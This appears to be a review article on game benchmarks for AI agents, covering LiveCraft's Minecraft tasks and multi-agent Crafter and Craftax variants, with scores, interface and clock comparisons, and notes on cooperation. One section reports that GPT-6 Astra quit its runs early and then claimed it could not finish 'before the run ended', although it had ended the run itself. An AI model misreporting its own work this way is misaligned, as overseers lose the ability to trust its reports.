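Here n is the number of tokens the model generates before it acts, and κ is the number of tokens that count as one second, set to 64. A model that writes 640 tokens acts ten seconds late, however fast its servers are. On 50 web and game tasks at high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 70% of the time with the game paused, 30% on the token clock and 14% in real time. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 70% to 34% and 24%. Much of the loss remains even when server speed doesn't count, because the models generate too many tokens before they act.

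These tasks last minutes at most and need little planning. Minecraft adds hours of travel, crafting and fighting, and pausing the clock there is much less help to an agent that plays from the screen.

### The tasks in LiveCraft

*LiveCraft*, released in November 2026, has 79 tasks that run on Minecraft's Java Edition. Eight survival stages, labelled A to H, cover the progression from wood and shelter to the dragon fight. Each starts from a prepared world, so an agent that can't find iron can still attempt the Nether. The Nether stage supplies equipment and a lit portal, and the agent must collect blaze rods and ender pearls and return. An agent has two hours per stage.

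The continuous ten-hour run to the Ender Dragon, called the mainline, has 76 checkpoints, nearly all of them identical to checks in the stages.

The other 70 tasks are maps made by Minecraft players, including mazes, puzzles, combat arenas, obstacle courses that require precise jumps (parkour), and "droppers", where the player falls down a shaft and has to land safely. The default set of 29 tasks consists of the stages, the mainline and two maps from each of ten categories.

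A separate program, the verifier, reads the game's internal state, such as the player's inventory, position and statistics, and records when the agent first meets each condition. The agent can't see this information. A survival task's score is the percentage of its checkpoints that the agent passes. Each map has 100 points spread over its goals. An agent solves a task only if it gets full credit. Dying sends the player back to the spawn point but doesn't remove credit. A run ends after 50 deaths, or 200 on the mainline.

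### Three interfaces and two clocks

The researchers tested the same tasks with three ways of seeing and acting:

- With the screen interface, the model can request a screenshot of 960 by 540 pixels or send a command that holds keys, turns the camera or clicks for up to 20 seconds of game time. Each command returns one new screenshot. The model sees nothing between screenshots, and the player stands still until the next command.
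- Basic tools replace the pictures and keys with text and 26 commands, which roughly match what an ordinary player can do. The model can mine one block if it is visible and within 4.5 blocks, for instance, or walk to a point up to 64 blocks away if the route requires no digging. These tools also keep a map of explored places and let the model save notes.
- Macro tools are 48 commands that include whole routines for collecting a number of blocks, crafting an item with all its ingredients, and fighting the dragon. They read the loaded state, including buried ore, the same advantage that *EviCraft* measured. On the real-time clock, they also make the player eat and avoid danger while the model thinks.

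To get iron ore with the screen interface, the model has to recognise the ore in the picture, walk up to it, aim and hold down the mouse button. With basic tools, it gives the position of an ore block in view. With macro tools, it specifies iron ore and a program carries out the steps to get it.

Each interface runs on both clocks. On the turn-based clock, the world moves only while an action is being carried out. Time spent thinking still counts toward the two-hour or ten-hour limit, because the limit is set in real time.

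### Results for the four agents

The researchers ran Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for coding agents, and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. All four used medium reasoning effort. The table shows the average score over the eight survival stages, with the number of stages solved in parentheses.

| Model | Screen, real time | Screen, paused | Basic tools, real time | Basic tools, paused | Macro tools, real time | Macro tools, paused |
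|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.3 (0) | 38.4 (0) | 51.2 (2) | 81.0 (5) | 98.9 (7) | 94.1 (6) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.7 (0) | 21.0 (0) | 48.0 (2) | 70.5 (3) | 95.5 (7) | 95.5 (7) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 12.8 (0) | 21.4 (0) | 35.0 (0) | 45.2 (2) | 94.2 (6) | 83.8 (4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.5 (0) | 15.8 (0) | 28.6 (0) | 75.7 (4) | 80.6 (5) | 87.2 (5) |

No agent playing from the screen solved any of the 29 default tasks in either timing mode. Claude Opus 5.5 solved three of the other 50 maps from the screen in real time.

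The interface affected scores more than the model did. Every agent with macro tools scored far above Claude Opus 5.5 playing from the screen, mostly because of the macro routines. Claude needed 48 responses per stage with macro tools in real time, compared with 188 when playing from the screen.

In real time on the mainline, Claude passed 25 of the 76 checkpoints from the screen, 37 with basic tools and 68 with macro tools. The only mainline run that defeated the dragon was Claude's with macro tools and a paused clock, and it doesn't count as solved because it passed only 73 checkpoints. Claude didn't need the paused clock for the fight itself. With macro tools in real time, it solved seven of the eight separate stages, and its average of 98.9 is possible only if it missed one checkpoint in the Nether stage. So it must have completed the dragon-fight stage, which starts the agent with what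 it needs.

The team of Gemini 4 Argon agents that finished Minecraft had no ready-made routines of this kind. It wrote 2,783 programs of its own and died 605 times, according to *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*.

The survival routines were much less useful on the player-made maps, since a routine for mining diamonds, for example, doesn't help in a maze. In real time on the 20 default maps, Claude averaged 10.8 playing from the screen, 28.4 with basic tools and 39.6 with macro tools. The other three agents gained less than four points when they moved from basic to macro tools.

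### How far the agents got from the screen

The next table shows how many checkpoints Claude Opus 5.5 passed in each stage with the screen interface.

| Stage | Checkpoints | Passed, real time | Passed, paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Wood and shelter | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| B: Stone tools and food | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| C: Iron tools | 15 | 2 | 8 |
| D: Diamond mining | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| E: Nether resources | 11 | 2 | 2 |
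| F: Stronghold search | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| G: End portal access | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| H: Dragon fight | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Claude managed most of the opening and little of what follows. Its five checkpoints in the stronghold search were for crafting blaze powder and for making and throwing eyes of ender, which the agent can do without travelling. A score of 50 on this stage therefore doesn't mean that the agent got halfway to the stronghold, and no agent reached it in real time.

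On the iron, diamond and Nether stages, no agent scored above 20 from the screen in real time. These stages require a player to explore underground or fight, and one setback can use up a run. In one game, GLM-5.3-Flash died underground, lost its equipment, and spent the rest of the run looking for the place where it died, even though the game paused while it chose each action. In another, it had the direction of the stronghold but got lost among trees in the dark. It died 11 times and never got within 800 blocks of its target.

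### Testing the clock

Pausing the world raised the screen scores of three agents by 4 to 9 points and lowered DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's by 7, but none of the four solved a stage. These changes depend on very few runs. Most of Claude's gain came from the iron stage, where it went from two checkpoints to eight, and all of DeepSeek's loss came from the stone stage, where it went from ten to three. No agent solved a stage when the world ran at half or a quarter of its normal speed either.

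The agents did die less often, with deaths across all screen runs falling from 10.5 to 5.7 per hour of game time. In real time, 14 to 44 seconds of game time passed between actions, depending on the agent, and the player was defenceless throughout.

Pausing also reduced how much of the game the agents played, because thinking counts toward the two-hour limit. Paused runs covered 3 to 19 minutes of game time on average, compared with 23 to 107 minutes for real-time runs. Of the 24 paused runs by the three agents other than GPT-6 Astra, 22 ran out of time. The test therefore shows that slow reactions aren't the only obstacle, but not how far a paused agent would get with more time.

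Judging by the real-time runs, more time might not help much. Agents playing from the screen averaged 20.6 points per stage, earning 13.1 of them in the first quarter of the game time they played and only 3.5 in the second half. In 13 of the 32 runs, the agent passed no checkpoint. Agents with basic tools gained 12.6 points in the second half. The researchers suspect that memory is part of the reason, since basic tools keep a map and notes while an agent playing from the screen has to remember what it has seen.

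A language model also assigned a main cause to each unsuccessful run. Of the 224 screen runs on the stages and default maps, it attributed 65 to getting lost, 55 to stopping early, 50 to dying and only three to being too slow. These labels are rough, because a player who dies during a long pause between actions counts as a death rather than as too slow. *MineExplorer*'s reviewers also found that navigation was the most common cause of failure.

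Pausing the game mattered much more once the agents had basic tools. It then raised every agent's stage average by 10 to 47 points, and each agent solved at least two stages. An agent benefits from extra time when it knows what is around it and can act reliably. This helps to explain why pausing mattered so much in Aggarwal and Welleck's short games, where everything the agent needs is on one screen.

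### Testing what the agent sees and how it acts

To separate seeing from acting, the researchers kept the clock paused and changed the agent's observations and actions independently. In one version, they added a line of text to each screenshot with the player's position, direction, health, hunger, inventory and the block in front of it. In another, they replaced the screenshots with the text observations from the basic tools but kept the keyboard and mouse. They then repeated the tests with the commands from the basic tools in place of the keys.

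| What the agent sees | How it acts | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | Keyboard and mouse | 38.4 | 21.0 | 21.4 | 15.8 |
| Screenshots and a line of text | Keyboard and mouse | 55.8 | 30.7 | 23.7 | 22.7 |
| Text | Keyboard and mouse | 38.6 | 42.2 | 45.1 | 27.7 |
| Screenshots | Basic tool commands | 32.6 | 29.8 | 24.4 | 16.0 |
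| Text | Basic tool commands | 81.0 | 70.5 | 45.2 | 75.7 |

Replacing the pictures with text helped three of the four agents, which suggests that they had trouble reading Minecraft's screen. But the text can also list every unobstructed block in the loaded part of the world and gives exact positions, so some of the gain may come from better information rather than from avoiding images. The fourth agent, Claude, scored the same with either one and did best with both, solving the stone stage, so it apparently gets something from pictures that the text leaves out.

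Commands made little difference when the agent still relied on screenshots. It no longer had to steer the camera or time its key presses, but it still had to find a target in the screenshot and give its position. Claude's score fell by six points. The screenshots in this version came from a different program and lacked the game's normal status display, which may explain some of that loss.

When the agent already had text, replacing the keys with commands added 28 points for DeepSeek, 42 for Claude and 48 for GPT-6 Astra. So difficulty with keys and mouse becomes a large obstacle once an agent knows where things are, but it isn't the main obstacle for an agent that can't interpret the screen. GLM-5.3-Flash gained almost nothing from the commands and stayed at 45 points, so something else limits it. It ran out of time in six of its eight stages with basic tools and a paused clock.

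This does not apply to tasks that require fast reactions. On the six default maps with parkour, droppers or combat, agents averaged at most 5 points in real time with any interface. Pausing the game raised the average to 11.2 with basic tools, but it stayed at 1.9 when agents played from the screen. On the other 14 maps, basic tools nearly tripled the average real-time score, from 9.6 to 28.0, and pausing did not improve it further.

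### When the agent decides to stop

GPT-6 Astra had the lowest screen scores of the four on the stages, which is surprising for one of the strongest models of 2026. It ended all 16 of its screen runs on the stages itself, eight on each clock, after 5 to 56 of the 120 minutes available. It admitted in its final messages that it hadn't finished. In one, it wrote that it couldn't complete the smelting and crafting "before the run ended", although it had ended the run itself with 78 minutes left.

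GPT-6 Astra also stopped early when it wasn't playing from the screen. Across 168 runs on stages and default maps with all three interfaces, it stopped early in 108, typically after 15 minutes, and 63 of those runs scored zero. *LiveCraft* also cites a separate computational biology test in which the model's median run lasted 33 minutes out of six hours.

The effect is clearest on the mainline with basic tools. In real time, GPT-6 Astra passed 6 of the 76 checkpoints and stopped after 31 minutes. With the clock paused, it played for the full ten hours and passed 33, within the range of the other three agents. The researchers conclude that it scores low because it stops early, and that it gets as far as the others when it keeps playing.

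Their own data support this only in part. When they slowed the world to half speed, GPT-6 Astra played the screen stages for 29 to 106 minutes, up from 5 to 42 minutes at full speed, but its average score rose only from 11.5 to 15.5. At quarter speed, three of its eight runs lasted the full two hours, and the average was 16.6. On the mainline with the screen and a paused clock, it used all ten hours and passed 12 checkpoints, while GLM-5.3-Flash passed 13, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 15 and Claude 31. So GPT-6 Astra's low screen scores probably reflect difficulty with the screen as well as a tendency to give up.

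An agent may also stop early because it is stuck. A score alone doesn't show whether an agent lacked the ability or had it and quit, so results for agents that choose when to finish should include how much of their time budget they used. Comparing agents only on runs that used the whole budget would introduce a new bias, because those may be the runs that were going well.

### How much weight the scores can bear

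Each agent was run once per task and setting, in one fixed world. A lucky cave near the starting point helps every agent in that world, but there are no repeat runs to show how much an agent's score varies by chance. The large differences between interfaces appear in nearly every agent and are safe to rely on, but differences of a few points between two agents on the screen are not. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 30.3 on the real-time screen stages and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 27.7, and a second attempt could easily reverse their order.

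All four models also used medium reasoning effort, which affects both how well a model decides and how long the game runs while it thinks. Aggarwal and Welleck's results suggest that higher effort would help more on the paused clock than in real time. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has found on other benchmarks that scores depend heavily on how much computing an agent may use and that newer models gain the most from a larger budget. A fixed budget may therefore understate what the strongest agents can do. As of early December 2026, nobody has published *LiveCraft* results for newer models.

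There is no human baseline either. The researchers have a full-score playthrough video for each of the 20 default maps, which shows that a person can complete them but not how often or how quickly. They have no such videos for the stages or the mainline.

The shorter tests give a rough comparison of people and models. One *Gym-Anything-RT* author tried 20 of its games for the first time and passed nine, taking 2.2 minutes per game on average, while GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the full set. In *Realtime-Bench*, 27 volunteers succeeded in 72% of their attempts at the game tasks, against 31.7% for the best agent. The volunteers acted about every 0.9 seconds, and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. On the web tasks, which depend more on following detailed instructions than on reacting quickly, the volunteers succeeded 7.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 52.2%.

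## Games whose technology tree needs several agents

Most of the agents described so far played alone, and Crafter's technology tree suits them because one player can reach every achievement. Adding players to the same world doesn't make it a test of cooperation, because each player can still build a table and dig for iron without help. Players can cooperate by using each other's tables or fighting side by side, but they may also only get in each other's way by taking the nearest ore. A tree requires cooperation when a player can't reach some achievements without help. Researchers have built multi-agent games that only permit cooperation and others that require it.

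### Four players in Crafter's world

*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) puts four agents into Craftax-Classic and keeps its 22 achievements. When two players act on the same block in the same step, only one, chosen at random, succeeds, so one piece of ore can't supply both. The agents trained for 100 million steps with independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent runs PPO on its own experience and reward.

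A player can use a table that someone else placed, and so can make a pickaxe without gathering the wood for a table. Fewer than 10% of the agents' table uses involved a table they had placed themselves, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen among the four players' tables at random. They helped each other without any incentive to do so. The average number of achievements per agent was still about the same as for an agent trained alone, although the groups placed furnaces and collected coal more often.

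When all four agents received the group's total reward to encourage cooperation, they unlocked fewer achievements than with separate rewards. They also did worse when Ye and colleagues encouraged competition by giving an agent 1 point for attacking another player and taking 0.5 points from the victim.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether an agent learns from watching a skilled player. They trained new agents alongside experts and varied how long the experts were visible. An invisible expert still placed tables that the learner could use, so the comparison isolates the effect of watching. The measure is

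CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ (A_half − A_solo) / E

Here E, the expert's average number of achievements, was 15.84. The learners averaged 14.44 when they could always see the expert (A_full), 14.68 when they saw it only for the first 50 steps of each episode (A_half), and 15.44 when they never saw it (A_solo). These values give −0.056. With an extra training objective meant to encourage social learning, the result was −0.010. Both results are within the margin of error of zero, so they show no benefit from watching the expert.

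### Craftax-MA

Al Omari and colleagues made the same change to the full nine-floor Craftax game. Craftax-MA accepts any number of agents, and the researcher chooses whether each agent receives its own reward or the whole group's. As in Ye's game, one player can complete the technology tree alone.

The main algorithm tested was multi-agent PPO (MAPPO). During training, its value function uses information from all the players, but each agent chooses its actions from what its own player can see. After one billion steps, MAPPO earned less than 15% of the maximum reward, or under 34 of the 226 points available to each agent, at every group size tested. The return per agent fell as the number of agents grew, and it fell more with shared rewards than with individual rewards.

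Al Omari and colleagues offer two explanations. One is noisy credit. An agent with a shared reward gets points when a teammate on the far side of the map kills a zombie, and training then reinforces whatever the agent happened to be doing at the time. In a simple model, the rewards of n players vary independently, each with variance σ². The variance of the shared reward is then

Var(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) = nσ²

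Only r₁ depends on the first agent's actions, so that agent needs about n times as many games to detect the effect of an action. The smaller drop under individual rewards fits this explanation well.

The other explanation is competition for resources. Under individual rewards, agents in larger groups were less likely to collect food, water, stone and other materials. This evidence is weaker because Al Omari and colleagues increased the number of animals along with the number of players, so food should not have become scarcer, and drinking from a lake in Crafter doesn't use it up. They also increased the number of enemies, which may have shortened the games. Adding players without adding enemies, or enlarging the world in proportion to the number of players, could separate these causes.

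### Craftax-Coop

One of Craftax's designers completed every achievement alone, which shows that its technology tree doesn't need several agents. Al Omari and colleagues therefore built a second game, Craftax-Coop, that requires cooperation. It has exactly three players, and each player's role bars them from part of the tree.

| Role | What only this player can do | What it needs from the others |
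|---|---|---|
| Miner | Make pickaxes and so dig stone and ore; make and place torches; place stones | Food and water |
| Forager | Hunt animals, drink from lakes and fountains, plant and harvest crops | Stone and ore |
| Warrior | Make swords of stone or better; collect bows and make arrows | Food, water, stone and ore |

The Warrior also does twice the basic damage of the others, and the Forager can carry more food and water. All three can move, sleep, enchant equipment and improve their attributes.

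A player can broadcast a request for a material, which stays open for 10 steps, and a teammate who has the material can hand it over from any distance. Players can trade raw materials, food and water but not tools, so the Miner can't make everyone a pickaxe. To revive a dead teammate, a player has to walk up to the body and use the "do" action. The revived player keeps its possessions and returns with one health point. Players can injure each other by accident. The episode ends only when all three players are dead.

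Each achievement counts once for each agent that unlocks it, and all three agents receive the reward. The team's maximum is 581 points because the roles prevent some agents from unlocking some achievements. It would be 678 if every agent could earn all 226 points.

The stone sword shows how a short branch of Crafter's tree becomes a joint task:

1. The Miner makes a wood pickaxe beside a table and digs stone.
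2. The Warrior, with some wood and a table nearby, requests stone.
3. Within 10 steps, the Miner chooses the action that gives the stone to the Warrior.
4. The Warrior makes the sword.

A lone Crafter player needs the same materials but collects them itself. Here the Warrior has to request stone when the Miner has some, and the Miner has to notice the request and hand some over. Because the reward is shared, the Miner gains from giving stone away, but only if the Warrior then makes the sword. A diamond sword requires the same exchange much later in the tree, after the Miner has made an iron pickaxe and found diamonds.

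Food and water are more urgent. In ALEM, a 2026 game built on Craftax-Coop, a player loses about one point of each every 20 to 30 steps. At that rate, a Miner or Warrior that starts with nine points of each and receives no supplies runs out after 180 to 270 steps. An episode can last thousands of steps, so the Forager has to supply its teammates throughout the game.

### The team that traded most

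Al Omari and colleagues trained MAPPO, IPPO and PQN on Craftax-Coop for one billion steps, with three runs of each. PQN estimates the value of each possible action instead of adjusting action probabilities. To train a team with PQN, they treated the value of a joint action as the sum of the individual players' values.

MAPPO learned fastest at first but finished with the lowest return. It also traded the most, followed by IPPO and then PQN. MAPPO's Warriors made stone swords more often than IPPO's, while PQN's Warriors never made any, and the PQN team never completed the exchange described above. MAPPO's extra trade didn't lead to a higher return, but the three final returns were close, so the result doesn't show that trading hurts.

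The scoring helps explain this. A stone sword is one of Craftax's basic achievements, worth 1 point, so a Warrior that makes one in every game adds less than 0.2% of the maximum team score. Trading earns no points and takes steps that the players could use for their own achievements.

Trading food and water could be worth far more, because it keeps players alive. But when Al Omari and colleagues watched fully trained agents play, the agents had learned to exchange goods but not to keep each other supplied, and most of them died of hunger or thirst.

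The number of trades is therefore a poor measure of cooperation, because a drink that saves a teammate's life counts the same as a stone the receiver never uses. How often Warriors make stone swords is better evidence, because a Warrior can make one only if a useful gift reached it in time. Survival among the Miners and Warriors would be better still, since neither can last long without the Forager. Blocking all gifts and measuring how far the team's return falls would show directly how much trading contributes to it.

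### Food, water and longer training

Hunger harms a player long after the mistake that caused it, so an agent has trouble connecting the two. To test whether this was limiting MAPPO's performance, Al Omari and colleagues added 0.1 to the reward for each unit of food or water a player gained and subtracted 0.1 for each unit it lost. An agent can't collect unlimited reward this way, because the player's food and water are capped and it can only regain units it was already penalized for losing. The extra reward mostly changes when the agent learns that it has done something useful.

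The return rose noticeably, so the agents could play better than they had learned to with the ordinary reward. Part of the difficulty of Craftax-Coop therefore comes from delayed consequences, which are also a problem for agents that play alone.

Longer training helped much less. When Al Omari and colleagues trained MAPPO for five billion steps in total without the extra reward, the return improved by only 2% of the maximum, or about 12 points, over the last four billion. By the end, the agents reached the Gnomish Mines, the third of the nine floors, in fewer than 2% of episodes. They had barely seen most of the game, so these results are little evidence of how teams would cooperate on the lower floors.

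### ALEM and the newest results

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) extends Craftax-Coop into ALEM, which loosens the roles but adds tasks that players have to carry out together. Some blocks, creatures and building sites require two or three players to act in the same step, while others require one player to start the job and another to finish it within a time limit. The game picks new targets every episode, so agents can't memorise a fixed routine. Players have to stand next to a target, so ALEM also tests whether they can meet, which trading at a distance does not.

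Any player can attempt another role's work, but the attempt succeeds with probability 1 − α, where α sets the difficulty. On the Easy setting (α = 0.3), a Warrior that tries to make a pickaxe succeeds 70% of the time and needs 1.4 attempts on average. On Hard (α = 0.9), it succeeds 10% of the time and needs ten attempts on average, so cooperation goes from mostly optional to nearly required. The time limit for finishing a teammate's job also drops, from 9 to 17 steps on Easy to 3 to 6 on Hard.

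ALEM has 93 achievements worth 376 points, including 27 new ones, worth 159 points, for coordinated actions. Unlike Craftax-Coop, it counts each achievement once for the whole team, so percentages from the two games aren't comparable. Tessera and colleagues trained four algorithms, including MAPPO, IPPO and a version of PQN, and reported the best result at each difficulty.

| Difficulty | All points, 100 million steps | All points, 1 billion steps | Coordination points, 100 million steps | Coordination points, 1 billion steps |
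|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 15.1% | 21.4% | 20.0% | 22.0% |
| Medium | 14.2% | 19.9% | 17.0% | 19.8% |
| Hard | 9.4% | 15.3% | 5.6% | 17.6% |

On Hard, the share of coordination points tripled between 100 million and one billion steps, while the share of ordinary points rose only from 12.2% to 13.6%. Tessera and colleagues trained their strongest algorithm, HyperMARL-IPPO, on Hard for three billion steps. It reached 18% of all points, and its coordination reward was still rising at the end, after its ordinary reward had levelled off. MAPPO in Craftax-Coop had stopped improving after one billion steps. ALEM rewards agents directly for acting together, which may be why they kept improving, but the games and algorithms differ in other ways.

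Three of the researchers also played as a team, with no practice round, and scored 26.6% on Easy and 22.1% on Hard. The Hard session lasted 455 of the 10,000 steps allowed, and nobody died. These are single games by people who helped design ALEM, so they show that better play is possible but don't show how well an ordinary team would do.

Tessera and colleagues also trained agents in several versions of the game to measure how much their behaviour depended on each other. They calculated how much a teammate's private information helps to predict an agent's next action. This was 0.31 with several players but no roles or joint tasks, 0.38 with roles, and 0.61 in the full game on Easy. A similar measure, of how one player's actions relate to a teammate's later ones, rose from 0.32 to 0.41 and then 0.61. Results vary widely between runs, especially in the versions with roles, so the increase from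 adding roles could be chance. The larger increase came with the joint tasks, which suggests that they make players depend on each other more than roles alone do.

The number of trades was also a poor measure of coordination in ALEM. The team of language models that traded most earned less than half as much coordination reward as a team that traded far less.

The trained agents never completed ALEM's construction tasks, even after one billion steps. A shelter, for example, takes 10 wood and 5 stone, and the players must then act together at the building site. The need to gather materials first also delays Crafter's iron pickaxe, but ALEM's tasks require a teammate in the right place as well. alem-world's download page, *Alem RL Baselines*, offers 120 of the trained agents, so other researchers can examine these failures without repeating the training.

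## Teams of language models in a shared Crafter world

Unlike the trained teams in Craftax-Coop and ALEM, language models can join a team without practice, because they can read the rules, discuss how to divide the work and tell each other what they have found. In ALEM's Hard setting, Tessera and colleagues found that three copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro with no training in the game earned 15.4% of the available points, about the same as the best team trained for a billion steps. Most language models did far worse, and the average over 13 models was 6.2%.

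Agents take time to write plans and messages, and may then commit to several actions in a row. Teammates finish planning at different moments, and a message can reach an agent that is in the middle of something else. Researchers therefore have to decide whether the game waits for the slowest model, and whether thinking and talking use up the team's time.

### Multi-agent Crafter

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Decentralized Generative Agents with Adaptive Hierarchical Knowledge Graph for Cooperative Planning*, put several agents into Crafter's world with the shared goal of collecting a diamond as soon as possible. The game ends when any agent succeeds. Each agent has its own view, inventory and health. Agents can give each other materials and tools, and a navigation command walks an agent to a chosen resource, so the model doesn't have to choose every movement. Any agent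 could reach the diamond alone, so teammates help only if they save time.

All the agents run on GPT-4o. Each agent keeps its own memory graph, and all the graphs have the same design. Every experience is a point in the graph, linked to the goal the agent was pursuing, such as placing a table. The goals are linked in the order the agent pursued them, and a further layer summarises its long-term progress. Before each decision, the agent receives a summary of its latest goal along with what it can see. Yang and colleagues also programmed Crafter's technology tree into the memory, so the agent can find out which prerequisites an action still lacks.

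Messages have a fixed form in which an agent reports what it sees, what it is carrying, what it is trying to do and what help it needs. The agents also have a fixed order. The leader makes tools and hands them out, each later agent helps the one before it, and the last one eventually looks for a diamond.

The table shows the average number of steps before any agent on the team reached each point, over ten runs.

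| Team | Iron | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with a plain list of past actions | 77 | 281 | 335 |
| One agent with the graph memory | 55 | 119 | 140 |
| Two agents with the graph memory, no messages | 68 | 120 | 150 |
| Two agents with the graph memory and messages | 64 | 112 | 121 |
| Six agents with the graph memory, no messages | 63 | 119 | 141 |
| Six agents with the graph memory and messages | 63 | 82 | 85 |

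Yang and colleagues report that two agents needed 63% fewer steps, and six agents 74% fewer, than a single agent that had only the list of past actions. Compared with a single agent that had the same graph memory as the teams, the reductions were 14% and 39%. Results varied by about 30 steps between runs, so the two-agent reduction could be chance, but the six-agent reduction is too large for that.

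The graph memory made a bigger difference than the teammates. The agent whose memory was a plain list lost track of what it had done and placed several tables. It reached the diamond in only 60% of its games. Its average of 335 steps presumably leaves out the failures, so the real gap in steps is probably wider. But some of the improvement must come from the programmed technology tree, since an agent that can look up a missing prerequisite doesn't have to remember it.

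Adding agents that didn't exchange messages saved no time. They often worked on the same task or went for the same piece of wood, which only one of them could collect. Messages didn't speed up the search for iron either. The six agents that exchanged messages saved time later, by placing a furnace sooner and collecting the diamond about four steps after making the iron pickaxe, compared with 21 steps for the lone agent. One of them had probably already found a diamond while the leader worked on the tools.

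The six agents took a total of 512 actions in those 85 steps, while the lone agent took 140. The step count also leaves out the time the models spent writing messages, which a later version of the game accounts for.

### Resources that need several agents at once

Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026), in *COOP²*, changed the rules of multi-agent Crafter so that a single agent can't collect the more valuable resources. They describe cooperation through four kinds of constraint:

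- participation or capability, meaning that enough able agents take part
- place, meaning that they stand close enough to the target
- time, meaning that they act in the same step
- dependency, meaning that they already have the tools or materials the task requires

| Resource | Agents needed | Tool each agent must carry | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 1 | None | 1 |
| Stone | 1 | Wood pickaxe | 10 |
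| Coal | 2 | Wood pickaxe | 25 |
| Iron | 3 | Stone pickaxe | 25 |
| Diamond | 3 | Iron pickaxe | 80 |

If a resource needs p agents, the team collects it only when

N_tool ≥ p, N_near ≥ p and N_now ≥ p

Here N_tool is the number of agents with the right tool, N_near the number within one cell of the resource, and N_now the number that choose to collect it in that step. If three agents with stone pickaxes stand around an iron ore and one chooses to drink instead of collecting, N_now is 2 and nobody gets iron. When an attempt succeeds, every participant receives the resource.

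The researchers compared three communication setups. In the first, the agents exchange no messages. In the second, a leader sends instructions to the others and waits for all of them to reply before making its own plan. In the third, the agents speak in turn, and each one hears everyone who spoke before it. A message interrupts an agent that is carrying out a plan, and the agent then decides whether to resume the plan or write a new one.

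The game advances only when every agent has a plan ready, so one slow model holds up the whole team. A game ends when it reaches a limit on steps or real time, whichever comes first, so time spent thinking, talking or waiting leaves less time to play.

The experiment covered three models (GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and the open-weight Llama 4 Scout), teams of three and six, and a second game, CUBE, in which agents push heavy blocks together. There were 36 settings in total, with five runs of each.

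### Scores with and without talking

The table gives the average score in multi-agent Crafter and the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Team | No talking | Leader | Speaking in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-5.4 | 809 ± 406 | 267 ± 174 | 182 ± 85 |
| Three GPT-5.4-mini | 147 ± 142 | 39 ± 24 | 29 ± 6 |
| Three Llama 4 Scout | 30 ± 8 | 24 ± 7 | 18 ± 6 |
| Six GPT-5.4 | 691 ± 304 | 230 ± 167 | 35 ± 15 |
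| Six GPT-5.4-mini | 87 ± 35 | 142 ± 89 | 27 ± 6 |
| Six Llama 4 Scout | 33 ± 8 | 51 ± 7 | 20 ± 12 |

Without communication between agents, GPT-5.4 did best by a wide margin. It moved on from wood to tools and more valuable resources, while the smaller models often kept chopping trees. *COOP²* concludes that communication helps weaker models but hinders the strongest one, whose own plans are already good enough. It adds that a leader must be capable, since GPT-5.4-mini as leader sometimes assigned other agents tasks they lacked the tools to do.

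Some parts of this conclusion have stronger evidence than others. The drop from 809 to 267 is 2.7 times its standard error, so it is probably real, although its size is very uncertain. The rise from 87 to 142 for six GPT-5.4-mini agents is only 1.3 times its standard error and could easily be chance. Llama 4 Scout is better evidence that a leader helps a weak team, because its rise from 33 to 51 is small but consistent. The researchers also say that going from three to six silent GPT-5.4 agents lowered the score by 15%, but a difference of that size isn't meaningful when the runs vary this much.

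### Does talking hurt strong models?

Teams that talked completed far fewer steps within the real-time limit, which complicates the comparison. Three GPT-5.4 agents completed 100 steps on average without talking, 68 with a leader, and 54 when they spoke in turn. The next table shows points per step, with the number of steps completed in parentheses.

| Team | No talking | Leader | Speaking in turn |
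|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-5.4 | 8.2 (100) | 4.0 (68) | 3.4 (54) |
| Three GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 (117) | 0.5 (88) | 0.5 (62) |
| Three Llama 4 Scout | 0.5 (63) | 0.4 (59) | 0.6 (29) |
| Six GPT-5.4 | 9.9 (68) | 4.8 (46) | 1.6 (21) |
| Six GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1 (82) | 2.2 (63) | 1.2 (23) |
| Six Llama 4 Scout | 0.6 (53) | 1.0 (50) | 1.2 (14) |

Speaking in turn gave Llama 4 Scout its lowest total scores but its most points per step, for both team sizes. GPT-5.4 still earned the most points per step without talking, so lost steps explain only part of its drop in score when agents talked.

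Early stops may explain more than the table suggests. A team earns little until it has tools and then earns quickly, so a game that stops early loses its most productive part. Six GPT-5.4 agents that spoke in turn played only 21 steps. In the earlier version of multi-agent Crafter, six talking agents needed about 29 steps to make their first stone pickaxe, which is required to mine iron. A score after 21 steps is almost no evidence of whether the conversation improved the team's plans. Limiting games only by the number of steps would show whether it did, and might change the ranking.

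The score also rewards work that needs no cooperation. At the listed values, 81 pieces of stone, which one agent can dig alone, are worth more than ten diamonds. The printed instructions give a diamond as the agents' goal, but a team that gathers to collect one could score less than a team whose members each keep digging stone.

In CUBE, where moving a heavy block takes several agents pushing at once, six GPT-5.4 agents scored 6 with a leader and 1 with either alternative. This is weak evidence against the idea that a leader always hurts GPT-5.4's performance, because the table for that game gives no spread between runs.

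ALEM provides a better test because agents can attach messages to their actions, so talking takes no game time. When Tessera and colleagues switched off messages in the Hard setting, the share of coordination points earned by the team of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, and the share earned by the weaker Gemma 4 31B fell from 8.8% to 3.8%. Ordinary points changed much less. Gemini gained more from talking, and it used 36% of its messages to arrange when to act, compared with 22% for Gemma.

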